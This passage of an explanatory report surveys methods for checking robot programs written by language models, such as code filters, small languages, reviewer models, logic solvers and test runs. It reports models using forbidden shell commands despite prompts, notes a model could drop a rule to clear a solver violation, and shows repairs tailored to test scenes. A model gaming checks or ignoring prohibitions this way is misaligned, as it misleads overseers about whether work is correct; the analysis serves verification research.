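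The layout of a description can help people notice simple flaws in the code. In one task, the code was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000. Five of ten people noticed this when the description was written in ordinary paragraphs, and eight of nine did when Virk and Liu set out the method in separate steps. When they also listed two alternatives for each step, only four of nine noticed. The alternatives seemed to help on some other tasks, but the groups were too small to be sure.

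A simulated preview shows how the robot will move, which code and descriptions don't. For example, a person could watch a cup pass over a laptop, if the simulation includes the laptop. In *RoboCritics* (Kim, White and colleagues, 2026), 18 people used a chat window to have GPT-4o write programs for a robot arm. Everyone could replay a simulation of the result. Half of them also had automatic checks for problems such as collisions and excessive speed, with a button that sent each problem back to the model to fix.

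The researchers scored the programs from 0 to 10 for safe and efficient movement. People who had the checks averaged 6.78 on the first task and 6.67 on the second, while people who had only the preview averaged 5.56 and 5.44. On the third and hardest task, the difference was too uncertain to show that the checks helped. So people who could watch the simulation still left problems in their programs that software could find. But the comparison favours the group with the checks, because the same five checks produced the scores. Everyone had a preview, so the study doesn't show how much the preview helped. The scores also didn't measure whether a program did what the person wanted.

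Automatic fixes may make people less careful, and a person who approves a program without looking at it adds no information about what they wanted. One participant admitted to being "kind of lazy", assuming that the code would work after a fix and pressing the buttons again if it didn't. Another got a fix that left the robot stuck trying to avoid an object when it should have gone over it.

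## Checking the code before it runs

People miss many errors when they review a program, but software can also check it in a fraction of a second, before the arm moves. The errors it can find depend on what it compares the program with. The simplest checks use a list of forbidden commands, and the most thorough use exact rules about what the robot must achieve or must never do. None of these checks can compare the program directly with what the person wants.

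### Forbidden code

Liang and colleagues' 2022 system refuses to run any program that contains an `import` statement or a call to `exec` or `eval`. An `import` could give the program access to Python's libraries, including ones that delete files or open network connections. `exec` and `eval` run text as code, so a program could use them to assemble a forbidden command that a filter would not recognise.

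A checker that rejects forbidden commands is more dependable than a prompt that prohibits them. Councilman and colleagues had six models write programs for configuring servers and told them not to use shell commands, which can run almost anything on the machine. The models still used shell commands in 130 of 1,260 programs. The researchers' checker rejected all 130, including nine that did the job correctly.

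These filters protect the computer but not the robot's physical surroundings. The cup program contains no forbidden code, so they would let it through. Li and colleagues point out that a program can stay within its software permissions and still command an unsafe movement.

### Functions that exist

A checker can find a call to an invented function, such as `place_gently`, before it stops the robot with a cup in its gripper. Here is a bare-bones version for the desk robot:

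```python
import ast

INPUTS = {"find": 1, "get_pos": 1, "pick": 1, "place": 2, "say": 1}

def check(program):
    for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(program)):
        if isinstance(node, ast.Call):
            name = node.func.id
            if name not in INPUTS:
                return f"{name} does not exist"
            if len(node.args) != INPUTS[name]:
                return f"{name} has the wrong number of inputs"
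    return "no errors found"
```

`ast.parse` checks the program's grammar and raises an error if a bracket is missing. The loop then compares every function call with the robot's five functions. It rejects `place_gently(cup, sink)`, which isn't one of the five, and `place(cup)`, which lacks a position. It accepts `find("cpu")`, because any text is a valid input to `find`, and a program that places a cup before picking it up.

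*A Generative Partially Specified Finite State Machine Approach to Complex Behaviour Planning* (Ratnayake, Pritchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot planning system with a similar check built in. A model writes a plan that names the robot's behaviours and what to do if one fails, and a validator compares the plan with a description of what the robot can do. Bad plans typically had invalid names, invalid inputs or incorrectly nested behaviours.

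Newer models make fewer of these mistakes. On simple tasks, with at most four places to visit and some alternatives in case a place was unreachable, all 100 of GPT-5's plans were correct in form and meaning, compared with 80 of GPT-4o's. Three people judged the plans with the help of a simulator. Code Llama, a much smaller model, produced 20 correct plans out of 50 when the prompt contained no example. When the prompt contained one, it returned the example. A copied example would probably pass a check on names and inputs, since its author presumably used real ones.

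### A smaller language

Another approach is to give the model a language in which fewer mistakes are possible. Chen, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-powered Natural-to-Robotic Language Translation Framework with Correctness Guarantees*, replaced Python with a language of twelve commands. Their system is called NRTrans. A program to fetch a bottle might look like this:

```
approach bottle;
grasp bottle;
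backward 2;
```

A compiler checks the program and, if every line follows the language's rules, translates it into Python code for the robot. Otherwise, it returns a short message about the mistake, and the model tries again. For example, `goto 1;` fails because `goto` needs two coordinates. The language also requires positive numbers, so that `forward` can't make the robot go backward.

The researchers tested the system on 25 tasks for a mobile robot with an arm. The table shows how many programs compiled, after any corrections, and how many did what the task required.

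| Model | Compiled | Did the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with examples in the prompt | 24 | 21 |
| GPT-4o, without examples | 23 | 17 |
| Gemma2-2b, with examples | 23 | 17 |

Gemma2-2b has only about two billion parameters, so matching GPT-4o without examples is a good result. Without examples, 12 of GPT-4o's programs compiled at the first attempt, and the error messages raised this to 23. But at least six of those 23 did not do the task, even though the scoring ignored the robot's position.

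The "correctness guarantee" in the NRTrans paper's title covers only whether a program uses commands that exist, with the right number and kind of inputs. Compiling doesn't check whether the values suit the instruction. For the test task "Go forward a little", both `forward 0.1;` and `forward 50;` compile. Compared with ProgPrompt, an earlier method in which models write Python, NRTrans produced on average 53.6% more programs in a form that could run automatically, but only 9.6% more that did the task.

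The small language also limits what a robot can do. It has no loops or conditions, so a program can't check whether a cup is empty. The published list of commands includes one for grasping an object but none for letting it go.

A restricted language could also rule out some errors of meaning. The desk robot might have a command `to_sink` that accepts only objects on a list of empty drinking cups, so the compiler would reject a program that sends the pen holder to the sink. But the designer would have to anticipate pen holders, or at least cups that shouldn't go in a sink.

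### A second model as reviewer

A language model can look for problems that nobody listed in advance. *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) used one to review household plans before a robot carried them out. The plans are lists of actions in words, not code. In one example, an eight-step plan for making tea has the robot pour the tea twice and never put any tea in the water.

The reviewer checks the plan one action at a time. Its prompt contains the task, the neighbouring actions and a list of conditions taken from a translation of the task into formal logic. The reviewer can keep the action, move it, delete it or insert a missing step. It repeats the review until the plan stops changing.

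The researchers compared the plans with reference plans for the same tasks. The original plans came from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. The table gives the average number of errors per plan.

| Version | Missing steps | Extra steps | Order errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 10.28 | 9.14 | 16.48 |
| Review by Llama 3.2 1B | 11.18 | 9.13 | 15.12 |
| Review by Claude | 10.17 | 8.32 | 9.47 |
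| Review by Claude, without the logic | 10.25 | 8.25 | 9.80 |

When Claude reviewed the plans, order errors fell by 43%, but missing steps hardly decreased, although the reviewer was also supposed to insert them. When Llama was the reviewer, missing steps increased. Leaving out the logic made little difference, so the improvement came almost entirely from the model's own judgment.

Even the fall in order errors may be partly due to the scoring. Grigorev and colleagues count an order error at every position where the plan differs from the reference, plus one for every step beyond the reference's length. A plan can therefore never have more order errors than steps, and deleting a repeated step can lower the error count without improving the order of the remaining steps. The scoring also penalises plans that do the job differently from the reference.

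In *Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies*, Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested a reviewer that summarises a program and compares the summary with the instruction. They used a real robot arm and withheld some facts about the scene. The success rate was 10.6% with or without the review. The review reduced irreversible actions from 53 to 29, but it also caused more programs to fail to compile. The researchers attribute the poor results to the reviewer reporting problems that didn't exist when it had no real feedback.

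A reviewing model is most useful when its mistakes differ from those of the model that writes the code. Suppose the writer gets 20% of its programs wrong and the reviewer overlooks one in five of those, whatever the mistake. Then 4% of all programs are wrong but pass review. Suppose instead that half of the mistakes come from an assumption that both models make, and the reviewer overlooks all of them. If it still overlooks one in five of the rest, the figure rises to 12%.

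Different models can make the same wrong assumption. In one task, Councilman and colleagues asked six models to write programs that copy a file from one location to another. They meant both locations to be on the remote computer that the program was configuring, but didn't say so in the request. Each model wrote ten programs, and none of the 60 was correct, because the models took the file from the computer that was sending the commands. A reviewer who understood the request the same way would have approved the programs.

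A reviewer that receives only the instruction and the cup program has no more reason to think of pens than the model that wrote the program. Giving the reviewer a photograph of the desk would probably help more than using a better reviewer. Li and colleagues raise the same concern about a related method, in which a model reads robot code and predicts what the code would do. They write that someone has to compare these predictions with real runs, especially if the predicting model shares the assumptions of the model that wrote the code.

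### Rules that a solver can check

A specification consists of exact rules, so checking a program against one doesn't depend on a reviewer's judgment. Many rules for robots involve time, because something must happen eventually or must never happen along the way. Engineers write such rules in temporal logic, which adds a few symbols to ordinary logic:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G *p* | *p* is true now and at every later moment |
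| F *p* | *p* is true now or at some later moment |
| *p* U *q* | *p* stays true until *q* becomes true |

Here are two rules for the desk robot. They apply to every object *c*, and "full" means that there is liquid in it:

G (full(*c*) → upright(*c*))

drinking_cup(*c*) → F in_sink(*c*)

The arrow means "if … then". The first rule requires a full cup to always stay upright, and the second requires every drinking cup to eventually be in the sink. Looking at the desk and the sink afterwards would normally show whether the robot followed the second rule but not the first, since a cup that is upright at the end may have tipped on the way.

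A logic solver is a program that searches for a situation in which every statement in a set is true, and it can often prove when there isn't one. To check the cup program against the first rule, an engineer gives the solver the program's steps, a description of the desk, and a description of what each function requires and changes. The engineer then adds the opposite of the rule, which is that at some moment an object is full and not upright.

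If the solver finds a situation that fits all these statements, the program can break the rule, and the situation shows how. If the solver proves that no such situation exists, the program obeys the rule in every case the descriptions allow, whereas a test run covers only one case.

Suppose the description of `place` states that the arm may tilt whatever it carries. The solver would find that `cup_3`, which contains the coffee, could tilt during the third call to `place`, so the program would fail the check before it runs.

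Rewriting the program with the same five functions wouldn't help. The coffee is in a drinking cup, so the second rule requires the robot to take it to the sink, but the robot can't carry it without the risk of tilting it. The two rules conflict, and a solver can detect this too. The robot could then report the conflict instead of choosing one rule.

Li and colleagues describe a test of Lang2LTL, which translated commands for a walking robot into temporal logic and passed them to a planner. It translated 52 commands correctly, and the planner rejected the 12 that were impossible to satisfy. Code as Policies behaved acceptably on 23 of the 52 and didn't explicitly recognise the impossible ones, although it handled reworded commands better than Lang2LTL.

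A proof is reliable only if the descriptions it starts from are accurate. If the vision software mistakenly reports that a full coffee cup is empty, the rule about full cups doesn't apply and the program passes. The program also passes if `place` tilts the cup but is described as keeping it level.

### Generate, verify and revise

Each new request still needs its own rules. In Ahn and colleagues' system, NeSyRo, a language model writes these rules as a specification and then writes the program. It works from the instruction, the robot's observations and a list of skills, which gives the conditions each skill needs and the changes it makes. A solver named Z3 checks the program against the specification. If the program breaks the specification, the model receives a description of the violation and tries again until the solver accepts the result.

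The system then goes through the program skill by skill and estimates whether each one can work in the scene as the robot knows it:

confidence = plausibility × feasibility

A language model scores plausibility between 0 and 1. Planning software sets feasibility to 1 if the skill's conditions hold and 0 otherwise. If the confidence is too low, the model writes a short program, called a "probe", to find the missing information. The probe goes through the same checks before it runs. After the probe runs, the model rewrites the main program from that skill onward.

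In one real test, the instruction was "Clean up the desk". The middle drawer was locked, but the robot had no information about this, so a program without these checks failed. With NeSyRo, the robot first checked which drawers were locked, then checked whether the unlocked ones were empty, and then cleaned up the desk.

Ahn and colleagues also measured each part's contribution in simulation, using GPT-4o-mini. They withheld different amounts of information about the scene and ran ten varied trials in each setting. The table shows average success rates in percent across their four types of task.

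| Method | Over half of key facts missing | A few missing | Random selection missing | None missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program as first written | 18 | 31 | 21 | 73 |
| With the solver check | 23 | 36 | 18 | 79 |
| With review by a model | 25 | 46 | 30 | 85 |
| With the solver check and probes | 61 | 68 | 60 | 86 |

Across all four settings, the solver check alone raised average success from 36% to 39%, while the full system reached 69%. Most of the improvement therefore came from gathering facts about the scene. A solver can prove that a program matches its specification, but the program can still fail if a drawer is locked and neither the program nor the specification accounts for that.

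On the real arm, the full system succeeded in 57.5% of trials, compared with 10.6% for programs without any checks, and the number of irreversible actions fell from 53 to 7. It also helped a stronger model, OpenAI's o3, whose success rate on long simulated tasks with missing facts rose from 45% to 75%.

The weak point is that one model writes both the specification and the program. When the solver finds a violation, the model rewrites both, so it can remove the violation by dropping a rule. It can also leave the same case out of both. If the model treats all the cups as empty, it will write no rule about full cups and no code to handle them, and the solver will accept the program at the first attempt.

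The probes might not help either. The robot checks whether a drawer is locked because the description of the opening skill lists an unlocked drawer as a requirement. If the description of `pick` didn't mention a cup's contents, the planning software would approve the step. A low plausibility score could still trigger a probe, but only if the language model had information that counted against the step.

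Specifications written by models can also be wrong. Li and colleagues cite a benchmark, Planetarium, in which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Of its translations, 96.1% were valid in form and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% described the right problem. A solver would have accepted most of these translations. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones probably do better.

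### A statement the person can confirm

Councilman and colleagues want the user to check the specification. Their system, Astrogator, handles programs in Ansible, a language for configuring computers. In their proposed design, a model translates the request into a "formal query", a statement that reads almost like English but has exactly one meaning. The user confirms or corrects the query. A model writes the program from the original request, and a verifier compares the program with the query.

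One of their requests is to move the file at `/scratch/file.txt` to `/home/user/data.txt`. The formal query is:

```
move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt"
```

The request left open which computer each location is on, and the word `remote` specifies it. Someone who had a different computer in mind could notice the mistake without being able to read Ansible. The query leaves out technical details the person may not know. For example, a person can approve `install numpy` without knowing that the package is named `python3-numpy` on one version of Linux, because the verifier looks up the name in a list experts prepared.

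Without running the program, the verifier works out which changes it would make to a computer whose initial state is mostly unknown, and compares them with the changes the query requires. The researchers tried this on the 1,260 programs that their six models wrote for 21 tasks. They also ran nearly all of them on virtual machines to see which worked.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 334 correct programs | 277 | 57 |
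| 926 incorrect programs | 70 | 856 |

Of all the programs, 27% were correct, compared with 80% of those that the verifier accepted. Many of the wrong rejections happened because the expert list allowed only one answer where several would work. In one task, the verifier expected the line `LC_ALL=C` and rejected programs that wrote `LC_ALL="C"`, which has the same effect.

The 70 incorrect programs that passed are more relevant to robots. Of these, 61 would have worked if some unstated assumption had been true. The file-copying task accounts for 49 of them, because copying the file from the wrong computer gives the right result if both computers have the same file.

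Another seven programs did something extra and unwanted. One request was to create a file if it didn't already exist, and some programs overwrote the existing file. The query specified what to do if the file was missing, but not that an existing file should be left alone. Putting the pens in the sink is a similar mistake, because a query such as `move drinking cups from desk to sink` requires the robot to move the cups but doesn't forbid moving anything else.

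Astrogator can list what a program assumes or does beyond the query, so that the person can object. For the cup program, a similar list might include "also moves a pen holder to the sink". This is more useful than a plain description of the program because it draws attention to something the person never mentioned. But the list can include only what the verifier tracks. A desk version that tracked the positions of objects but not liquids would list the pen holder but not the risk of spilling coffee.

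The study doesn't show how well people would use such a system. The researchers wrote all the queries themselves, and the verifier accepted programs without anyone reading the list of assumptions. The professionals in Virk and Liu's study often overlooked omissions when they read plain descriptions of code, and people might overlook them in a formal query too.

### When the specification has the same gap

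All these methods face an objection, which has four premises:

1. A proof shows only that the program meets its specification.
2. The specification comes from the person's instruction.
3. The instruction leaves out something that the person wants.
4. Whatever the instruction leaves out, the specification leaves out as well.

If all four are true, a program can ignore something the person wants and still pass. Suppose the only rule that a model derives from "clear the cups off the desk" is that every drinking cup must eventually be in the sink. The cup program takes all three drinking cups there, so the solver proves it correct. Here is how the program does when someone adds more rules:

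| Rule | Does the cup program obey it? |
|---|---|
| Every drinking cup is eventually in the sink | Yes |
| A full cup is always kept upright | Not guaranteed, since `place` may tilt it |
| Everything except the drinking cups stays where it is | No, because the pens move |
| Nothing ever passes above the laptop | No, because the coffee does |

Every row uses the same code and desk. The program passes if nobody wrote the rule about full cups, no matter how powerful the solver is.

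The first premise is true by definition, and the third is true of most everyday requests. The other two are easier to dispute. Lahiri uses the term "intent formalization" for translating informal requests into rules that software can check, and research on it offers several ways to dispute these two premises.

One objection to the fourth premise is that a model can add rules from its general knowledge. Lahiri describes an experiment in which models read descriptions of Java functions and wrote conditions that the results had to meet. The conditions caught one in eight of the real bugs in a large collection, including some that an older tool had missed. So a specification can be useful even when a model derives it from informal text. A model that has to list what must never happen might well include spilled coffee, even if it wouldn't account for spills while writing the steps. But the conditions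 missed most of the bugs, so the objection weakens the premise without refuting it.

Another option is to test the specification before relying on it. Lahiri proposes measuring its soundness (whether it accepts correct results) and its completeness (whether it rejects incorrect ones). To measure completeness, software alters a correct result in various ways and counts how many of the altered versions the specification rejects.

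Suppose a simpler desk has two empty cups and the pen holder on it. In the correct result, the two cups are in the sink and the pens are still on the desk. The rule about drinking cups accepts this, so it is sound in this case. Now consider three altered results:

| Altered result | Does the rule reject it? |
|---|---|
| One cup is still on the desk | Yes |
| One cup is on the floor | Yes |
| The pens are in the sink too | No |

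The rule rejects only two of the three, so it has a gap. Tests like this can find mistakes that experts miss. In one of Lahiri's examples, a function had to return the elements that two lists have in common. Expert reviewers rated a specification for it as "strong", but it required only that every element of the result appear in both lists and that none appear twice. An empty list meets both conditions, so a function that always returned one would have passed.

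This helps only if the tests include the right altered result, and a person who forgot to mention the pens in the instruction will probably forget them in the tests too. Software could avoid this by moving each object on the desk in turn, which would include the pens even if nobody thought of them. Someone would then have to decide which changes matter, since moving a pencil by a centimetre probably doesn't. The table also compares only final results, so it would not show the route over the laptop.

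Another option is to ask the person, but only about cases where the answer makes a difference. TiCoder, which Lahiri helped develop, has a model write several programs for the same request and looks for inputs on which they disagree. It then shows the person an example and asks whether the result is right. If the request is to find the elements that two lists share, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the person says no, the system discards the programs that produce repeats.

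In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgments about model-written code rose from 40% with ordinary tools to 84% with TiCoder. This is good evidence that a few concrete examples can be easier to judge than a whole program. But the participants were programmers, and the tasks were small benchmark problems.

TiCoder can also ask only about points where the programs disagree. If some versions of the cup program used the sink and others used the kitchen counter, it could ask about the destination. If every version called `find("cup")` and moved whatever came back, it would not ask about the pens. The file-copying task shows that programs can all agree in this way even when they come from six different models.

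The robot's maker or owner could write some rules, such as the one about full cups, once and apply them to every program, so that the instruction doesn't have to supply them. Li and colleagues observe that small, stable requirements, such as speed limits and workspace boundaries, are easier to specify than the intent of a new instruction. The robot can also enforce some of these rules while it moves. Standing rules suit hazards that come up in many tasks. They are less suited to wishes that depend on the occasion, such as what to do with a half-full cup that someone may still be using.

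Lahiri accepts the core of the objection, since only the user can ultimately say whether a specification is correct. The replies work to the extent that they add information missing from the instruction. For example, after one accident with a keyboard, someone can write the rule about full cups, and the solver will apply it to every later program. The rule still depends on the robot being able to recognise a full cup, and no one can tell whether it can by reading the code.

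## Test runs and repair from what they show

The simplest way to find out whether a robot can recognise a full cup is to show it one and run the program. A coding agent can use such test runs to repair the program. The program runs in a simulator or on the robot, software records the execution trace, and a judge decides whether the run succeeded. If it failed, the model reads the trace, revises the program and runs it again. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes some systems that rewrite the program between attempts and others that let an agent revise it directly on a physical robot.

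The choice of test scenes matters as much as the number of runs. If the cup program ran on the original desk, a photograph of the sink would show the pens, and an agent could add a check. On a desk with only empty cups, the same program would work and the agent would see nothing to correct.

### One program in several worlds

*Deploying and Evaluating LLMs to Program Service Mobile Robots* (Hu, Lucchetti and colleagues, 2023) introduced RoboEval, which runs each program in several simulated worlds. The simulator has no physics, and each world is just a list of rooms, the objects in them, the people present, and the answers those people would give.

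In one task, the robot has to go to Alice's office and tell her to come to the lobby if she would like lunch. Each world has its own rule for the execution trace:

| World | Rule |
|---|---|
| Alice says yes | After going to the office and asking about lunch, the robot tells her to come to the lobby |
| Alice says no | The robot goes to the office and asks, but doesn't tell her to come to the lobby |

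A program that ignores Alice's answer and always sends her to the lobby passes in the first world and fails in the second. Using one rule per world also keeps each rule short, because neither has to cover both answers.

The rules apply to everything the robot does, so a lucky guess doesn't pass. If someone asks how many conference rooms have no markers, the robot has to check every conference room before it answers. *Robo-Instruct* describes a similar RoboEval-style task, in which the robot must bring a marker from the classroom that has no whiteboard. To pass, the robot must look for the right classroom as well as bring back a marker.

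### How programs failed in RoboEval

Hu and colleagues tested five models on 16 tasks, each worded five ways. Each model wrote 50 programs per wording. Some programs stopped with a Python error. Others tried something impossible, such as going to a room that didn't exist or picking up a second object when the gripper was already full. The other failing programs ran to the end but broke a rule. Invented places and objects caused 33.7% of the impossible actions for GPT-3.5 and 80.5% for StarCoder, a smaller model.

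The words that caused the most trouble were "come back and tell me". A correct program has to store the starting point before the robot leaves, as in this invented example:

```python
start = get_current_location()
go_to("Alice's office")
answer = ask("Alice", "Would you like lunch?", ["yes", "no"])
go_to(start)
say("Alice said " + answer)
```

Many programs left out the first line, so they had no place to return to. Some used a guessed location instead, and in one task sent the robot to a kitchen the request never mentioned. The models didn't make this mistake when the request named the place, as in "return to the mail room". GPT-4 broke rules only by speaking in the wrong place or getting the first or last action wrong. These errors are silent, since the robot may give the right answer in a room with no one there.

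The traces also showed that low scores on tasks that needed common sense, such as working out that beef jerky is a savoury snack, came mostly from wrong movements rather than a lack of common sense. When the researchers dropped the rules about where the robot had to go and kept only the common-sense ones, most scores rose considerably.

These five models are old, so their individual error rates probably don't apply to current ones. A more lasting problem is that nobody has written rules for a request someone has just made. Hu and colleagues therefore tried a check that needs no rules. They ran each new program in five randomly varied worlds and had the model write another if any run crashed or attempted something impossible. All five models improved, but for some tasks, three never produced a program that ran, even with 100 retries. This check would accept the cup program, which doesn't crash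 and attempts nothing impossible.

### What the model sees after a run

In CaP-X, Fu and colleagues compared different kinds of feedback by testing 12 models on seven simulated tasks, with 100 trials of each task in every setting. Seven of the researchers also wrote programs with the same primitives, and these programs succeeded in 88.5% of trials on average. No model matched that with a single attempt at low-level code. But the researchers had run and revised their programs, for two to three weeks on the hardest tasks, so the gap partly reflects the value of test runs.

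Programs succeeded less often when the primitives they called did less. Success also fell when the programs had to rely on real vision instead of exact object positions, and when the function descriptions had no usage examples. More programs crashed with lower-level primitives, but crashes explain only part of the drop in success.

The models could then revise their code over several turns. The form of the feedback made a large difference:

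| Feedback after each turn | Result |
|---|---|
| Printed output and error messages | Better than a single attempt for most models |
| The same text plus the camera image | Worse than the text alone |
| The same text plus a description of what had changed | Best of the three |

Text helps partly because the better models add `print` commands that show where objects are. The description comes from a separate model, which compares the images from before and after the attempt and writes down the differences and whether the task is complete. Fu and colleagues suggest that models did badly with raw images because they rarely train on code and pictures of physical tasks together. All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may handle images better.

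CaP-Agent0, the agent developed from these tests, uses the written descriptions and a library of nine helper functions taken from successful programs. At each turn, it also generates nine candidate programs and has a model combine them into one. It works with low-level primitives, yet it matched or beat the human-written programs on four of the seven tasks. The human-written programs had to run from start to finish without help, whereas CaP-Agent0 could look at a failed grasp and write new code.

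### When the task changes

LIBERO-PRO is a benchmark that alters tasks from an older one, LIBERO. One alteration swaps the positions of objects. Another changes the instruction, for example from putting the moka pot on the stove to putting the frying pan there. Fu and colleagues ran CaP-Agent0 on 30 of these tasks, 50 times each, and compared it with three vision-language-action models (VLAs). The table shows the average success rates, in percent, of CaP-Agent0 and π0.5, the best of the three VLAs.

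| Type of task | π0.5, objects moved | CaP-Agent0, objects moved | π0.5, new instruction | CaP-Agent0, new instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick out an object | 17 | 22 | 1 | 18 |
| Reach a stated goal | 38 | 26 | 0 | 17 |
| Find a bowl by its location | 20 | 12 | 1 | 14 |

The other two VLAs averaged 0% throughout. With new instructions, CaP-Agent0 reached 14% to 18% and no VLA averaged more than 1%, which supports the idea that a program adapts more easily than a VLA when the instructions change. With moved objects, π0.5 did better than CaP-Agent0 on two of the three types.

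CaP-Agent0 still failed most of the time. Its vision software often outlined the tomato sauce when the program asked for the alphabet soup, and the arm knocked over neighbouring objects because nothing planned a path around them. *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* reran CaP-Agent0 on the benchmark and reported an average success rate of 23%, compared with 18% in the original tests, so a difference of a few points between two systems may mean little.

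### Tracing a failure to one function call

An agent can score much higher if it can debug a program over many runs. *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces an "execution engine" that records the inputs and outputs of every function call, along with camera images from just before and after the call. The agent opens only the records that seem relevant to the failure.

In one task, a household robot had to pick up a radio from a table. It found the radio but never reached it. The trace showed that the vision had worked but the navigation function kept returning `PLANNING_ERROR`. The program was sending the robot to within about 20 centimetres of the table's edge, and the planner rejected those positions because of the risk of a collision. The agent changed the program to try several directions of approach and did not change the vision or grasping code.

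ASPIRE saves each successful repair as a short note that describes the symptom, the fix and the conditions in which the fix applies. The note enters the shared library only after a second agent has used it to reproduce the success.

On 60 LIBERO-PRO tasks, programs that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote without test runs succeeded 14% of the time. The execution engine and the library together raised this to 62%. Adding a search that tries several programs in each round and builds on the best ones raised it to 72%.

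The jump from 14% to 62% reflects both the library of notes and debugging, but results on a separate set of longer tasks help show how much each contributes. Lu and colleagues measured 5% success on these tasks with neither. Adding notes from 90 other tasks raised this to 31%, and adding debugging raised it to 48%. The notes didn't help on every task. Success on one task fell from 78% with an empty library to 2% with notes from 50 tasks, then rose to 70% with notes from 90.

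With Claude Opus 5.5, ASPIRE averaged 99% across 80 LIBERO-PRO tasks and 100% on seven tasks that are largely the same as those in CaP-X. Robot programs can therefore do better than CaP-Agent0's low scores suggest. But ASPIRE practises on 15 layouts of each task before the scored runs, whereas CaP-Agent0 writes a new program for every layout. Asking a robot to clear a desk once is closer to CaP-Agent0's test conditions.

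### Checks at every stage

A single verdict at the end of a run says little about which part failed, so a report on each stage can make a program easier to repair. *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* spreads the checking across the whole process, with a separate agent for each job:

| When | What the agent checks |
|---|---|
| Before writing code | Whether the plan fits the objects in the scene |
| Before running it | Whether the code contains invalid or unsafe patterns |
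| After the run | Whether each step worked |
| After the run | Whether the robot reached the goal |
| After a failure | What went wrong and what to change |

If the grasp worked and the placement failed, the next version can keep the grasp. When an action keeps failing, another agent practises it separately and returns a helper function. The system also tracks how well its saved functions perform. It treats new ones as experimental, marks them "verified" after repeated success, and stops using those that repeatedly fail. ASPIRE checks a note only when it enters the library, so a bad note can stay there.

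The system averaged 43.8% on LIBERO-PRO, compared with 23.2% for CaP-Agent0. Before the test, the system had also practised on tasks it chose itself and saved functions from them, so the comparison doesn't show how much the staged checks contributed. Like other reviewers, all five agents may approve of putting the pens in the sink if the request doesn't mention the pens.

### What fifty passes prove

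Suppose a program passes 50 test runs out of 50. If it fails with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* passes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit, at 95% confidence, is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a program passes all 50 of its test runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 5.8%, assuming the runs are independent. A program that fails at that rate, about once in 17 runs, would still pass 50 in a row about one time in 20.

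| Passes without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The limit holds only if the runs differ from each other as future runs will, and if the judge made no mistakes. Li and colleagues point out that repeating a simulation with every setting fixed gives the same result each time and adds no new samples.

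Choosing the best of many programs by their test scores also makes those scores weaker evidence. Suppose an agent writes 20 programs that each succeed 80% of the time, and tests each one ten times. The chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 90%. That program still fails one run in five on average, but only new tests would reveal this. Lu and colleagues therefore score the finished program on 50 layouts that the agent never used for debugging.

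More runs can't make up for a missing type of scene. Here is how the cup program would do on five test desks, assuming that the arm never drops anything:

| Test desk | All drinking cups in the sink | Nothing else moved | No full cup carried over the laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One empty cup | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Three empty cups | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Three empty cups and a laptop | Pass | Pass | Pass |
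| Two empty cups, a half-full one and a laptop | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Two empty cups and a cup of pens | Pass | Fail | Pass |

The program passes on every desk where all the cups are empty. A thousand varied runs on such desks would put the upper limit on its failure rate at 0.3%, but the program would still move the pens whenever a cup held any. Testing on randomly chosen real desks would help, but the sample can miss rare objects. If one desk in 50 has a pen holder that looks like a cup, a random sample of 50 desks has a 36% chance of including no such desk.

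A pass also covers only what the test measures. In one ASPIRE task, the robot has to push a plate to the front of the stove, with a bowl and a box in the way. Claude Opus 5.5's program pushed both aside first and succeeded in 84% of runs. If the bowl had been full of soup, pushing it could have caused a spill, and a person might not have counted those runs as successes.

### Repairs that fit the test scenes

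An agent that repairs a program after a failed run may fix only the failure it has just seen. In the trial where a function returned a grasp point about 10 centimetres from the robot's base, the model's next version contained a check like this, slightly simplified from the code that Fu and colleagues print:

```python
if np.linalg.norm(grasp_position) < 0.2:   # too close to the base
    grasp_position = cube_position
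```

This catches another wrong answer within 20 centimetres of the base but not one 30 centimetres away. Comparing the grasp point with the cube's position would have caught both. When several models proposed code and another combined the proposals, the first version more often included fallbacks for failures that hadn't happened yet.

The desk robot's program could get an even narrower repair:

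```python
for cup in find("cup"):
    if cup == "cup_4":     # this one holds pens
        continue
    pick(cup)
    place(cup, get_pos("sink"))
```

A repair that identifies objects by their assigned numbers works every time on the desk where the agent found the problem. If the recognition software later numbers the objects differently, the robot will put the pens in the sink again and leave a dirty cup on the desk.

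ASPIRE's results suggest that such narrow repairs do occur. On the task of putting a wine bottle on a cabinet, a program that Opus 4.6 wrote without test runs succeeded on all 50 final layouts, but the debugged program succeeded on only 12. In another task, the best programs from five successive rounds of search scored 62%, 60%, 60%, 18% and 86% on the final layouts, even though the search selected programs by their success on the practice layouts. These cases are exceptions, since debugging greatly raised the average on new layouts.

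Holding back some layouts for the final choice doesn't always solve the problem. Lu and colleagues used 15 extra layouts to choose between the debugged program and the best one from the search. In one task they chose a program that succeeded in 8% of the final runs, compared with 84% for the alternative. Chance would almost never cause such a large reversal, so the extra layouts may have differed from the final ones, or something may have gone wrong in the selection.

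Repeating the same process can also give different results. Three separate attempts to develop a program that opens the middle drawer of a cabinet ended with success rates of 0%, 100% and 0%.

### From the simulator to the robot

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a program behaves in simulation and on the robot. Fu and colleagues measured it for two simple tasks with cubes, using programs written by human experts and by a small model before and after extra training. Each percentage comes from 100 simulated trials or 25 real ones.

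| Programs by | Lift, simulated | Lift, real | Stack, simulated | Stack, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 93 | 92 | 73 | 84 |
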